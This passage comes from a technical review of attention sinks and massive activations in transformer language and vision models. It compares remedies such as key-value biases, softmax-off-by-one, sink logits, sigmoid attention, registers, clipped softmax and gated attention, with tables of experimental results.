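The likely reason is that the sink token still has to pass through the residual stream. Each layer computes the token's key from its current vector, using the same key matrix as for every other token. The vector therefore has to stay distinct from the others through all the layers, even as each block adds an update to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations keep it distinct in ordinary models. A learned input vector does not keep it distinct in the later layers.

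A key-value bias avoids the problem because each head learns its key and value directly. In a GPT-2 with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head, the biases add 18,432 parameters, placed directly in the heads that use them. The sink token adds 768 parameters, which all the heads in the network must share.

### The slot does not need to carry anything

The GPT-2 experiment does not show which half of the bias matters. The model might need a constant vector to add to the residual stream, which $v'$ supplies, or only a place to put unused attention, which $k'$ supplies. Gu and colleagues separated these two possibilities in Llama-type models with about 60 million parameters. They measured the sink ratio at the first token and at the added slot or token, using the same threshold for both.

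| Variant | Sink ratio, added slot or token | Sink ratio, first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 18.2% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned sink token | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 | Yes, at the sink token |
| Key-value bias | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 | No |
| Key bias, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 | No |
| Value bias only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 | Yes |

A key with a value of zero works as well as a full key-value bias, and a value without a key has no effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues also tried a value-only bias in GPT-2, and massive activations remained there too. This counts against the idea that models use massive activations because they lack a constant to add, since a value-only bias adds a constant to every head's output. The small models lacked somewhere for heads to send attention without disrupting their output.

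The key-bias variant removes the massive activations without supplying a constant vector. This answers the possible objection that a value-only bias is the wrong kind of constant because it adds $v'$ in full at every token, whereas the implicit attention bias shrinks when a head attends to something else.

Gu and colleagues then fixed the slot's value at a vector of chosen length, which every head that used the slot had to add to its output. As they increased the length from 1 to 5 to 20, the sink ratio at the slot fell from 70.0% to 44.4% to 1.5%, while the ratio at the first token rose from 0.1% to 3.7% to 25.9%. Massive activations returned along with the first-token sink. The validation loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout.

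This is some of the best evidence for the common-cause hypothesis, because the experiment changes only how useful the slot is and the two phenomena return together. It also shows how easily a model switches between the two devices, and one cannot tell from the loss which one it has learned.

A further variant shared one bias among all the heads of a layer. When the heads shared both a key and a value, the sink tended to move back to the first token. Sharing only a key had less effect, plausibly because no single nonzero value works for every head, while a value of zero works for any head that should contribute nothing to the output.

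Sun, Chen and colleagues also tried adding a learned number to each query and each key, depending only on its position, so that a head could raise the score of the first position directly. Massive activations remained. This design adds no new slot for attention, so a head that attends to the first position would still receive the value of whatever word came first, and the model would still have to make that value small or constant.

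### Adding one to the denominator

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed a simpler remedy in a blog post, before massive activations had a name. His softmax has an extra 1 in the denominator:

$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{1+\sum_{l\le t}e^{s_{tl}}}.$$

The weights now add to less than one, and they all approach zero if every score is very negative. The survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues lists modified softmax functions and learnable attention biases as separate families of remedies, but this change belongs to both. As Sun, Chen and colleagues point out, it is a key-value bias with both vectors fixed at zero, because a key of zero always scores 0 and $e^0=1$.

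In their GPT-2 experiments, softmax-off-by-one did not remove the massive activations. The learned key seems to make the difference, since Gu and colleagues also used a value of zero and succeeded. With a learned key, a head can raise the slot's score when the head is idle and lower it when the head is active. With a fixed score of 0, the head has to lower every other token's score instead. In a text with 999 other tokens, all of them need scores around −11.5 for the slot to get 99% of the attention. An ordinary sink needs the same gap, so softmax-off-by-one lets a head do nothing but doesn't make that any easier. However, the two experiments used different architectures, and nobody has compared how the two designs affect massive activations in the same architecture.

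Such slots seem to lower the loss slightly. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) compared several of them by training small models with multiple seeds. In a 10-million-parameter model, softmax-off-by-one lowered the loss by 0.016 from a baseline of 4.212, and a learned sink logit lowered it by 0.019. A sink token made no clear difference (0.003, with a standard error of 0.004). At 350 million parameters, the sink logit's gain was 0.010, but the standard error was nearly as large. Gains this small are consistent with standard models already solving the problem well enough with their own sinks.

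### A sink logit is a gate that depends on the scores

A sink logit replaces the 1 in the denominator with $e^{b}$, where each head learns its own number $b$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as computing ordinary softmax attention and then multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1. Let $Z_t=\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_{tj}}$ be the usual denominator. Then

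$$\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{e^{b}+Z_t}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{Z_t}\cdot\frac{Z_t}{e^{b}+Z_t}=\alpha_{tj}\cdot\sigma(\ln Z_t-b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The tokens' relative weights do not change. The head only scales down its whole output when the total score mass is below the threshold $b$.

In a head with $b=4$ and 1,000 tokens that each score −6, $Z_t$ is about 2.5 and the factor is 0.04, so the head outputs almost nothing. If one token scores 8 instead, the factor rises to 0.98. But $Z_t$ also grows with the length of the text. With 100,000 tokens that each score −6, the factor is 0.82, so the head is active even though no token is more relevant. A learned key could compensate through the query, but because $b$ is a single number, the model would have to lower all the ordinary scores as texts get longer or fall back on an ordinary sink.

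### Massive activations in gpt-oss

Sink logits are also used at large scale. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that each attention head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which "enables the attention mechanism to pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 64 query heads in each of its 36 layers, and so 2,304 of these biases. The design is otherwise conventional, with pre-norm, RMSNorm and a version of SwiGLU.

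If the sink logit removed the heads' need for a sink token, gpt-oss should show neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano et al. found both at the first token, in the 20-billion-parameter model and the 120-billion-parameter one. Earlier measurements conflicted, as Chen, Tian and colleagues found massive activations in the smaller model and Qiu and colleagues saw none in gpt-oss. Model size does not explain the conflict, since Queipo-de-Llano et al. found massive activations at both sizes. On balance, the evidence now indicates that massive activations persist in gpt-oss, although for the larger model it consists of a plot for a single mathematics problem.

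Sinks are harder to measure in gpt-oss than in Llama because gpt-oss alternates between layers with full attention and layers with a window of 128 tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that a windowed layer cannot attend to the first token once it has left the window, so a missing sink there reflects the architecture, not what the heads have learned. For later tokens, only the full-attention layers are informative. Queipo-de-Llano et al. accordingly saw sink strength rise and fall from layer to layer.

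They suggest that massive activations persist because the sink logit has no value vector, so a real token must still supply the constant that the model adds. The experiments by Gu and colleagues make this doubtful, because a key bias with a zero value vector removed massive activations entirely. The sink logit's fixed score is at least as plausible a cause, since a head cannot adjust it to the query. Results from 60-million-parameter models may also not carry over to models at least a few hundred times larger. Testing a gpt-oss-like model with a learned key and no value vector would help decide between these explanations.

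### Weights that do not compete

Adding a slot leaves the rest of softmax intact, but Gu and colleagues also tried removing the normalization. In sigmoid attention, each token's weight depends only on its own score, $\alpha_{tj}=\sigma(s_{tj})$, so the weights need not sum to one. The table gives their results for 60-million-parameter models. "ELU plus one" equals $e^{s}$ for negative scores and $s+1$ for positive ones.

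| Attention function | Weights sum to one | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| Plain dot product, can be negative | No | 0.0% | 3.99 |

After training, the researchers divided the attention weights by their sum to compute a sink ratio for the unnormalized functions. This test is demanding because a head with only tiny weights would still count as having a sink if the first token's weight were by far the largest.

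The two sigmoid rows are the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the division by the sum. The unnormalized version has hardly any sinks, while the normalized version has more than softmax. Sinks are expected with normalization, because when all scores are well below zero, $\sigma(s)$ is almost equal to $e^{s}$, so normalized sigmoid attention closely approximates softmax. The plain dot product is weaker evidence, since its loss is much worse and poorly trained models tend to have fewer sinks anyway.

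Massive activations also appeared in models whose attention weights were positive and summed to one, and were absent from the models without sinks. In a 1-billion-parameter model, replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention lowered the sink ratio from 45.1% to 2.5% and removed the massive activations. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

With both sigmoid attention and softmax-off-by-one, a head needs extreme scores to attend to almost nothing. Reducing the total weight on 1,000 tokens to 0.01, for example, takes a score of about −11.5 for each token. Yet massive activations vanished with sigmoid attention and persisted with softmax-off-by-one. This counts against the idea, from the BERT studies, that models produce huge values because idle heads need a wide range of scores.

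Competition between tokens may explain the difference. Under softmax, with or without the extra 1, a high score for the first token lowers the weights of all the others, so a sink is an effective way to silence a head. Softmax-off-by-one adds an alternative to the sink, but the sink still works. Under sigmoid attention, a high score for the first token leaves the other weights unchanged, so a sink does not help silence the head. Gu and colleagues similarly attribute sinks, at least in part, to the dependence of the weights on one another.

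*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) found that, in two-layer transformers trained on a copying task, attention functions with positive, normalized weights consistently produced more sink heads than functions that lacked either property. The paper also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models released by Ramapuram and colleagues, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, matched in training compute. On average, softmax heads gave a larger share of their total weight to a single token. That token need not be the first one, and the measurement covers only attention, so it doesn't establish that massive activations are absent at this size.

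Rectified functions instead allow attention weights of exactly zero. Ran-Milo's small models with such a function avoided sinks on a task that forces softmax models to form them. *Softpick* (Zuhri, 2025) introduced a rectified version of softmax for language models, in which attention weights need not sum to one. Models with 340 million parameters that used it had a sink ratio of 0% and no massive activations. With a rectified function, a head can give a token zero weight without an extreme score, so it can easily do nothing.

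Researchers still disagree about how much these changes harm models. Qiu and colleagues argue that removing normalization eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, small sigmoid models had a slightly lower loss than their softmax counterparts. The 1-billion-parameter sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss but remained stable during later fine-tuning. Any penalty was mild, but a single comparison at 1 billion parameters can't establish how it grows with model size.

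### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers such as DINOv2 have a learned token that summarizes the image and that every patch can attend to, but their massive activations still appear at patches. The affected patches vary from image to image, and the activations leave conspicuous artifacts in the attention maps. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding registers to give the model somewhere else to store global information.

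Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret registers as biases instead, because in the experiment described earlier, the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G, kept its accuracy of 87.0% when they fixed every register at its average. They repeated the test on masked autoencoders, another family of vision transformers, which carry a dummy token from pretraining. Fixing that token at its average left the accuracy of all three sizes unchanged, at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7%.

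They conclude that a model with registers is equivalent to one with explicit key-value biases. This is a fair description of the trained model, because a register with a fixed vector supplies a fixed key and value to every head. But the two differ in their effect on massive activations. In ViT-G, adding registers moves all the massive activations into register 3, which also receives most of the attention from the token that summarizes the image. Registers therefore behave like the sink token in GPT-2 and not like $k'$ and $v'$, presumably because registers, like the sink token, pass through the residual stream.

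*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) supports this reading. It adds an empty token to an already trained DINOv2 model and moves the outlier activations of certain neurons into that token. One token is enough to remove the high-magnitude artifacts from the attention map. The paper suggests that if an untrained token can take over the role of trained registers, their main purpose may be to hold large activations.

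*Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) disagrees in part. It finds that registers contain useful information about the image beyond what the summary token holds, and uses this information to improve performance on other tasks. Both results can be true, because a register may contain information that another program can extract even though the model's own classification does not depend on it.

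Registers remain in use. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes them and reports cleaner attention maps. It also gives them their own rotary position encoding. Without one, a register's similarity to a patch depended on the patch's location, and a slot for unused attention works best if every token can attend to it equally well.

### Where key-value biases fail

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested key-value biases only in a small GPT-2 and said that larger models might behave differently. Owen and colleagues checked this in 2025 by training GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 billion, always with a start token.

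The original result replicated in GPT-2. The largest activations shrank considerably, and the added slot drew much of the attention. However, the model with biases did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, throughout training. The equal losses in the earlier experiments may therefore have hidden worse performance on downstream tasks.

The biases did not work in the Llama model. The table also includes Target Variance Rescaling (TVR), which rescales the weights during training to keep their spread near a target. The ratios are approximate because the medians are rounded.

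| Variant | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,800 | 50.3% |
| Key-value bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 490 | 49.6% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 52.5% |
| Key-value bias and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 230 | 52.0% |

Owen and colleagues count the key-value bias as a failure because the largest activation, 1,512, did not shrink. Yet the model with biases would no longer have massive activations by their own definition, which requires a value at least 1,000 times the median. It falls below that threshold only because its median rose almost fourfold, which is a weakness of the definition more than a success for the biases. The attention pattern confirms that the old mechanism survived, since attention concentrated on the added slot in layers 3 to 6 but returned to the start token after layer 6.

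TVR accounts for most of the reduction in the last row, which agrees with the earlier evidence that weight growth during training largely determines the size of massive activations. TVR did not remove the sinks, with or without key-value biases.

It is unclear why the biases worked in one model and not in the other. GPT-2 may be an unusually easy case. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), its sink depends heavily on the bias term in its query projection, and setting that term to zero shrinks the sink drastically. Such a term gives an added key a constant score for every query, and Llama models do not have one. But explicit biases also worked in the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, which were Llama-type. The start token cannot be the whole explanation either, because Owen and colleagues also used one in GPT-2. That leaves model size, length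 of training or some combination of these factors.

The failure weakens the claim that models build massive activations because they lack a bias. The Llama model had an explicit bias in every head and used these biases for four layers, but it still built massive activations. One could argue that the start token was simply a better place to send attention, which would fit gpt-oss. But then the hypothesis no longer predicts, before training, whether an explicit bias will work.

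These experiments give more support to the link between massive activations and sinks. Where a real token kept the attention, whether it was the start token in Llama, the sink token in GPT-2 or a register in DINOv2, it usually kept very large activations too. These activations disappeared where a slot outside the residual stream received the attention instead, or where attention weights were no longer normalized against one another. Supplying a bias seems to remove massive activations only if it also removes the sink from the residual stream, and larger models do not always learn to use the bias this way.

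## Changing the architecture: letting a head output nothing

An explicit bias gives a head another place to send its attention, but the head still has to score that slot far above the other tokens. The 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues that connected BERT's outliers to idle heads proposed two changes that let a head output almost nothing without a large gap in scores. The first rounds small attention weights to exactly zero, and the second multiplies the head's output by a learned factor.

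### Rounding small attention weights to zero

Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde\alpha_{tj}=\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\alpha_{tj}+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \gamma\le 0,\quad \zeta\ge 1 .$$

If $\zeta=1$, every weight below $-\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ becomes exactly zero. (The paper leaves out the first minus sign.) With $\gamma=-0.025$, the setting that gave the best 8-bit results in BERT, the cut-off is 0.024. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT on texts of at most 128 tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs nothing.

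Clipping lets a head output nothing without a gap between the logits or a token with a small value. With ordinary softmax, putting 99% of the attention on one of the 128 tokens requires its logit to be about 9.4 higher than the others. Clipping hardly affects a head that focuses on one token, since a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.8975. Once a weight is clipped to zero, it also passes back no gradient, so nothing pushes its logit lower.

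By the same arithmetic, even attention over 128 tokens vanishes once $\gamma$ is below −1/127, or about −0.008. The outliers in BERT-base shrink most sharply just beyond that point:

| $\gamma$ | Perplexity, 16-bit | Largest activation | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| −0.005 | 4.44 | 407 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 4.35 | 198 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 4.37 | 38.9 | 4.54 |
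| −0.025 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | 4.51 | 19.8 | 4.65 |

Bondarenko and colleagues measured the largest activation at the output of the attention layers, so these values cannot be compared with maxima from the residual stream. The perplexity of 1,294 has a standard deviation of 1,046, so little can be concluded from it except that the rounded model fails.

The best $\gamma$ depends on the length of the text. In a six-layer BERT trained with maximum lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, $\gamma=-a/T$ worked well at every length $T$ when $a$ was between 2 and 4. Uniform attention weights become zero when $a$ is slightly above 1, so this range leaves some margin. Stretching only the upper end, with $\zeta=1.03$ and $\gamma=0$, allows weights of exactly one but left the largest activation at 741, so the benefit comes from weights of exactly zero.

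### A gate on the head's output

Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$o_t=\sigma\big(g(x_t)\big)\sum_j\alpha_{tj}v_j .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $x_t$ is the attention layer's input at token $t$, and $g$ is a small learned function, separate for each head. A gate score $g(x_t)$ of −4.6 reduces the head's output to about 1% of its ungated value, regardless of where the head attends or how long the text is. To achieve the same reduction, an ordinary sink needs a value vector close to zero and a logit gap that grows with the length of the text.

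The sigmoid never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the gate of an idle head lower. The last step of Bondarenko and colleagues' hypothesis implies that this pressure should keep enlarging the outliers. Gating shrinks them instead, which suggests that avoiding a large gap matters more than reaching exactly zero.

In the simplest version, each gate reads 64 of BERT-base's 768 input channels and returns one number per token, which adds only 780 parameters per layer. Models whose gates started almost fully open still developed strong outliers, much like ordinary models, so adding a gate is not enough to prevent them. Starting the gates almost closed kept outliers small, but the models predicted badly. In BERT, starting values between about 0.25 and 0.9 avoided both problems.

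### Rounding the retrained models to 8 bits

Bondarenko and colleagues also trained a vision transformer (ViT-S/16) and a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a left-to-right language model. They then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits, using ranges fixed in advance.

Their main comparison also includes the effects of two other changes. Some OPT models were trained with weight decay on the learned normalization scales, and some vision transformers had an extra normalization after the layer that turns image patches into vectors. The table separates these cases and gives the best 8-bit result for each method.

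| Model | Standard, unrounded | Standard, W8A8 | Clipped softmax, W8A8 | Gated attention, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (perplexity) | 4.49 | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m (perplexity) | 15.84 | 21.18 | – | 16.25 |
| OPT-125m, extra weight decay | 15.96 | 39.46 | 37.20 | 16.02 |
| ViT-S/16 (accuracy) | 80.75% | 69.24% | 78.71% | 79.16% |
| ViT-S/16, extra normalization | 80.98% | 79.62% | 79.77% | 79.82% |

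In the vision transformer, either clipping or gating repairs most of the damage, but so does the extra normalization alone. With that normalization in place, clipping and gating add at most 0.2 points.

Clipping fails in OPT. Compared with a standard model that had the same weight decay, it made no clear difference to perplexity. The largest activation fell from 87.7 to 63.2, but the kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate, rose from about 2,100 to 19,700. Clipping looks harmful in the main comparison, where its perplexity is 37.20 against 21.18 for the standard model, but those two models had different weight decay.

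Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this failure. It may occur because each token in OPT attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the token at position $t$ has only $t$ attention weights. With their setting, $\gamma=-12/512$, evenly spread weights are clipped to zero only from the 44th token onwards. Earlier tokens still need a sink, and once the model has formed one, later tokens can use it too. In BERT every token attends to the whole text, so this problem arises only in short texts.

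Gating improves OPT's perplexity after 8-bit quantization, but a large gap remains in the bigger model. At 350 million parameters, gating lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 37.52 to 14.42, close to the gated model's 13.01 before quantization. At 1.3 billion, it lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 29.95, still far above the gated model's 12.21 before quantization.

The largest activation was similar in the two gated models, 65.4 in the smaller and 67.2 in the larger, so it does not explain the difference. Outlier features, which are channels with large values at many tokens, are a plausible cause. They seemed to account for much of the rounding damage in OPT-6.7B, and a gate that lets heads output nothing creates no training pressure to remove them. Bondarenko and colleagues did not measure how much these channels contributed.

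### Where the gate has to be

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gating at a much larger scale. It compared over 30 variants in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters. The longest training runs used 3.5 trillion tokens.

The next table covers 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers, and the column after it gives the average share of attention that went to the first token.

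| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one per channel | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the values, one per channel | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
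| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, at least 0.5 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate on each head's output nearly removes the sink. In layer 21, it cut the first token's share of attention from 83% to 4%. The gate has to be able to close for this to work. A gate that cannot go below 0.5 has almost no effect on the sink, although it has the same inputs and number of parameters.

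Gating the values cuts the largest activation by 88% but leaves much of the sink. In the paper's own measurements, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 29.7%, which contradicts its statement that value gating does not reduce attention to that token.

The partial effect makes sense because a value gate depends on the token that receives the attention. It can shrink the first token's value directly, so the model no longer needs a massive activation for that purpose. But the gated value is the same for every token that attends to it. If a head should copy something at one token and do nothing at the next, the gate cannot turn the head off for the second token alone, so the head must still move its attention to a sink. V-scale, which also acts on the values, had a similar effect in Chen, Lin and Yao's experiments.

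Gates elsewhere in the attention block improved perplexity only slightly. Perplexity was 5.981 with a gate on the queries, 6.016 with one on the keys, and 6.017 with one applied after the heads' outputs had been combined. None of these gates can make an individual head output nothing, because softmax still makes the weights sum to one after a gate has changed the queries or keys, and a gate on the combined output affects all heads together.

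Among the gated models in the table, the average gate value, the largest activation and the attention to the first token all increase from top to bottom. So the variants differ in how far their gates close, as well as in where the gates are and what they depend on. These differences are connected, because a gate with the same value for every input can't close without permanently disabling the head.

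### What gating changes apart from outliers

Gating the output lowered perplexity more than adding four experts with 400 million parameters, which gave a perplexity of 5.964. The gate that stays above 0.5 lowered it about half as much while the sink remained, so the improvement does not establish that sinks harm a model's predictions. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices act as a single linear map, and a gate between them makes the map more flexible.

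This explanation does not cover the gate that is the same for every input, which lowered perplexity to 5.917. Multiplying a head's output by constants adds no nonlinearity, and the output matrix could absorb the constants, so the gate does not let the model compute anything the standard model cannot. The lower perplexity must come from a change in how training proceeds or from chance variation between runs.

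Gated models also tolerated higher learning rates. When 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on a trillion tokens at a peak learning rate of 0.008, the standard model diverged, whereas the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078. Smaller massive activations could explain part of this difference, because large values increase rounding errors in 16-bit training. But the standard model still had trouble converging at that learning rate when Qiu, Wang and colleagues clipped the output of every block at 300 or at 100 instead of adding gates, so large activations are not the only source of the instability.

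The largest practical difference between the standard and gated models appeared on long texts. The researchers trained both models to read 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 by changing the position encoding, without further training. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the standard model scored 79.5 and the gated model 79.8 at 32,000 tokens before the extension. At 128,000 tokens after the extension, the standard model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8.

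Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the new position encoding. The logit gap a sink needs also grows with text length, which may add to the problem. A sink with a fixed gap of 11.5 would receive about 75% of the attention at 32,000 tokens but only about 43% at 128,000, while the score that closes a gate doesn't depend on length. The growing gap can't be the whole explanation, because the extension also lowered the standard model's score on texts of 4,000 tokens from 88.9 to 82.9, while the gated model lost only 2.4 points.

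The Qwen team at Alibaba, which led the study, released its experimental models, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also uses gated attention.

### Gates with and without access to the input

To examine what information a gate needs, Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates to their 7-billion-parameter Llama-type baseline and varied the number of gates and their inputs. "Current vector" means the token's representation in the layer where the gate acts.

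| What the gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current vector | One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector | Single gate | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | One per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
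| Nothing (a learned constant) | Single gate | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| The token's position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's initial embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

With one gate per head, the sink ratio is 6.4% when the gate has access to the current vector and 41.3% when it does not. Perplexity is the same in both cases, so better predictions do not explain the difference. The activation values of 186 and 202 are still above 100, and the paper gives no medians, so it is unclear whether these models have massive activations by the usual definition.

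A single gate shared by all heads leaves a sink ratio of 31.2%, which is consistent with the shared-gate result in the previous study. At most tokens, some heads have useful output to add and others do not, but a shared gate applies the same value to all of them.

The gate computed from the initial embedding depends on the current word but not on its context. It could switch off BERT's direct-object head at a comma, but it could not switch off Gemma's apostrophe head at the right tokens, because that head's activity depends on the previous token. The sink ratio with this gate is 31.1%, which suggests that the word alone predicts some of the times when heads are idle, but not most of them.

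The largest activations do not follow the sink ratio exactly. The single gate and the embedding gate leave almost the same share of sinks, but the largest activation is six times higher with the embedding gate. Constant gates roughly halve the largest activation in both studies, while most of the sink remains. Since a constant gate doesn't change what the model can compute, this effect too must come from training.

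The gradient-sink account is one possible explanation. The gate multiplies the gradient that each token sends back to the sink's value vector, so a gate below 1 reduces that gradient even if the attention weights stay the same. However, the model could offset a constant gate by enlarging its output matrix, so the reduction may not last. Neither study measured gradients at the sink, so the explanation remains untested.

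### A bias or a gate?

The usual description of sinks as implicit biases emphasizes the constant vector that they add. But a sink also takes attention away from everything else. Let $P_t$ be the sink's share of the attention and $b$ its value vector. Let $a_t$ be the output the head would have without the sink, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$o_t=(1-P_t)\,a_t+P_t\,b .$$

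The first term contains a scaling factor, $1-P_t$, which depends on the input and acts as a gate. The second term is the implicit attention bias. When a head attends almost entirely to a sink whose value is close to zero, only the scaling matters.

An and colleagues separated the two effects by training five versions of GPT-2. Below, $a_t$ is ordinary softmax attention over the real tokens, $P'_t$ is the share of attention that an added slot with a learned key would receive, $v'$ is a learned vector, and $S_t$ is a learned scaling factor that depends on the input.

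| Version | Output of a head | Scales $a_t$ | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $a_t$ | No | Yes |
| Fixed bias | $a_t+v'$ | No | Yes |
| Input-dependent bias | $a_t+P'_t\,v'$ | No | Yes |
| Key-value bias | $(1-P'_t)\,a_t+P'_t\,v'$ | Yes | No |
| Scaling factor | $S_t\,a_t$ | Yes | No |

The cleanest comparison is between the third and fourth versions, which differ only in the factor $1-P'_t$. Both add the same kind of vector in an amount that depends on the input, but only the version with the factor removes the outliers. An and colleagues conclude that outliers act as "context-aware scaling factors" and that neither a fixed nor an input-dependent bias explains them.

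The scaling factor also prevented outliers in a 120-million-parameter Llama-type model. It made GPT-2 more robust to compression. After the researchers deleted the smallest half of the weights, perplexity was 39.5 with the factor and 7,236 without it. Their 8-bit comparison quantized only the weights, so it does not show how well the model tolerates rounded activations.

The success of explicit key-value biases is better evidence for scaling a head's output than for adding a constant vector. Like the sink logit, a key-value bias acts as an input-dependent gate, here with the factor $1-P'_t$, but it also adds a vector. Gu and colleagues had already shown with key-only biases that the vector is unnecessary. Both the sink and the explicit bias seem to work by letting a head reduce its output when no update is needed.

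On this reading, the constant helps a head output almost nothing. A sink has to attract attention in every text without disturbing the head's output, and a token with a constant key and a small, constant value does this reliably. This also explains why trained models depend on the constant. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, they disabled the mechanism that let idle heads output almost nothing, whereas fixing the activations at their averages left it intact.

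"Bias" still describes the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers well. Gates did not remove these sinks. A gate can reduce a head's output to zero, but it cannot add a constant that the head's values do not contain.

The gating account has more trouble explaining why key-value biases failed in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Owen and colleagues trained. Every head in that model had a gate of this kind, yet the model still developed massive activations, whereas output gates suppressed them in models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. However, an output gate is easier to close. A key-value bias adds a slot that competes with the real tokens inside the softmax, so closing the gate this way requires the same large gap in scores as an ordinary sink. An output gate can close without that gap.

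Key-value biases and gates also start from different positions. If the added key starts near zero, as in An and colleagues' GPT-2 models, the slot initially receives about a thousandth of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens. This is like a gate that is 99.9% open, and Bondarenko and colleagues found that gates which start almost fully open leave strong outliers. The model may learn to use the first token as a sink before it learns to use the slot. But key-value biases worked in GPT-2 with the same kind of start, so this cannot be the only reason. Training one large model with key-value biases that start half closed would test whether the starting point matters.

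## Experiments that separate massive activations from attention sinks

Gates and unnormalized attention functions remove both massive activations and attention sinks. This result is equally consistent with one causing the other and with both arising from a shared need. Models that have one phenomenon without the other are more informative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reported several in March 2026, all variants of their 7-billion-parameter baseline.

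### Three changes to the normalization

One set of variants changes only how the model normalizes its vectors.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm, which acts on a block's output before it enters the residual stream:

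$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

With 4,096 channels, every block now adds a vector of length 64, apart from any learned scale. No block can add more than 64 to a single channel, so a step-up block can't write thousands at once. Reaching 520 takes at least nine blocks writing to the same channel.

The next variant keeps the normalization of the block's output but replaces the one at its input with QKNorm, which normalizes only the queries and keys, usually after the projection. The value matrix and the feed-forward blocks then receive the residual stream at full size, which makes massive activations a disadvantage. An activation of 2,600 in one channel would make the sink's value vector enormous unless the value matrix ignored that channel almost perfectly, and normalizing the block's output would then shrink the contributions of all the other heads.

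Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude instead that models generate massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. The variant is weak evidence for this. A huge channel could still fix the direction of a normalized key, so massive activations could still serve that purpose in the variant, yet it has hardly any.

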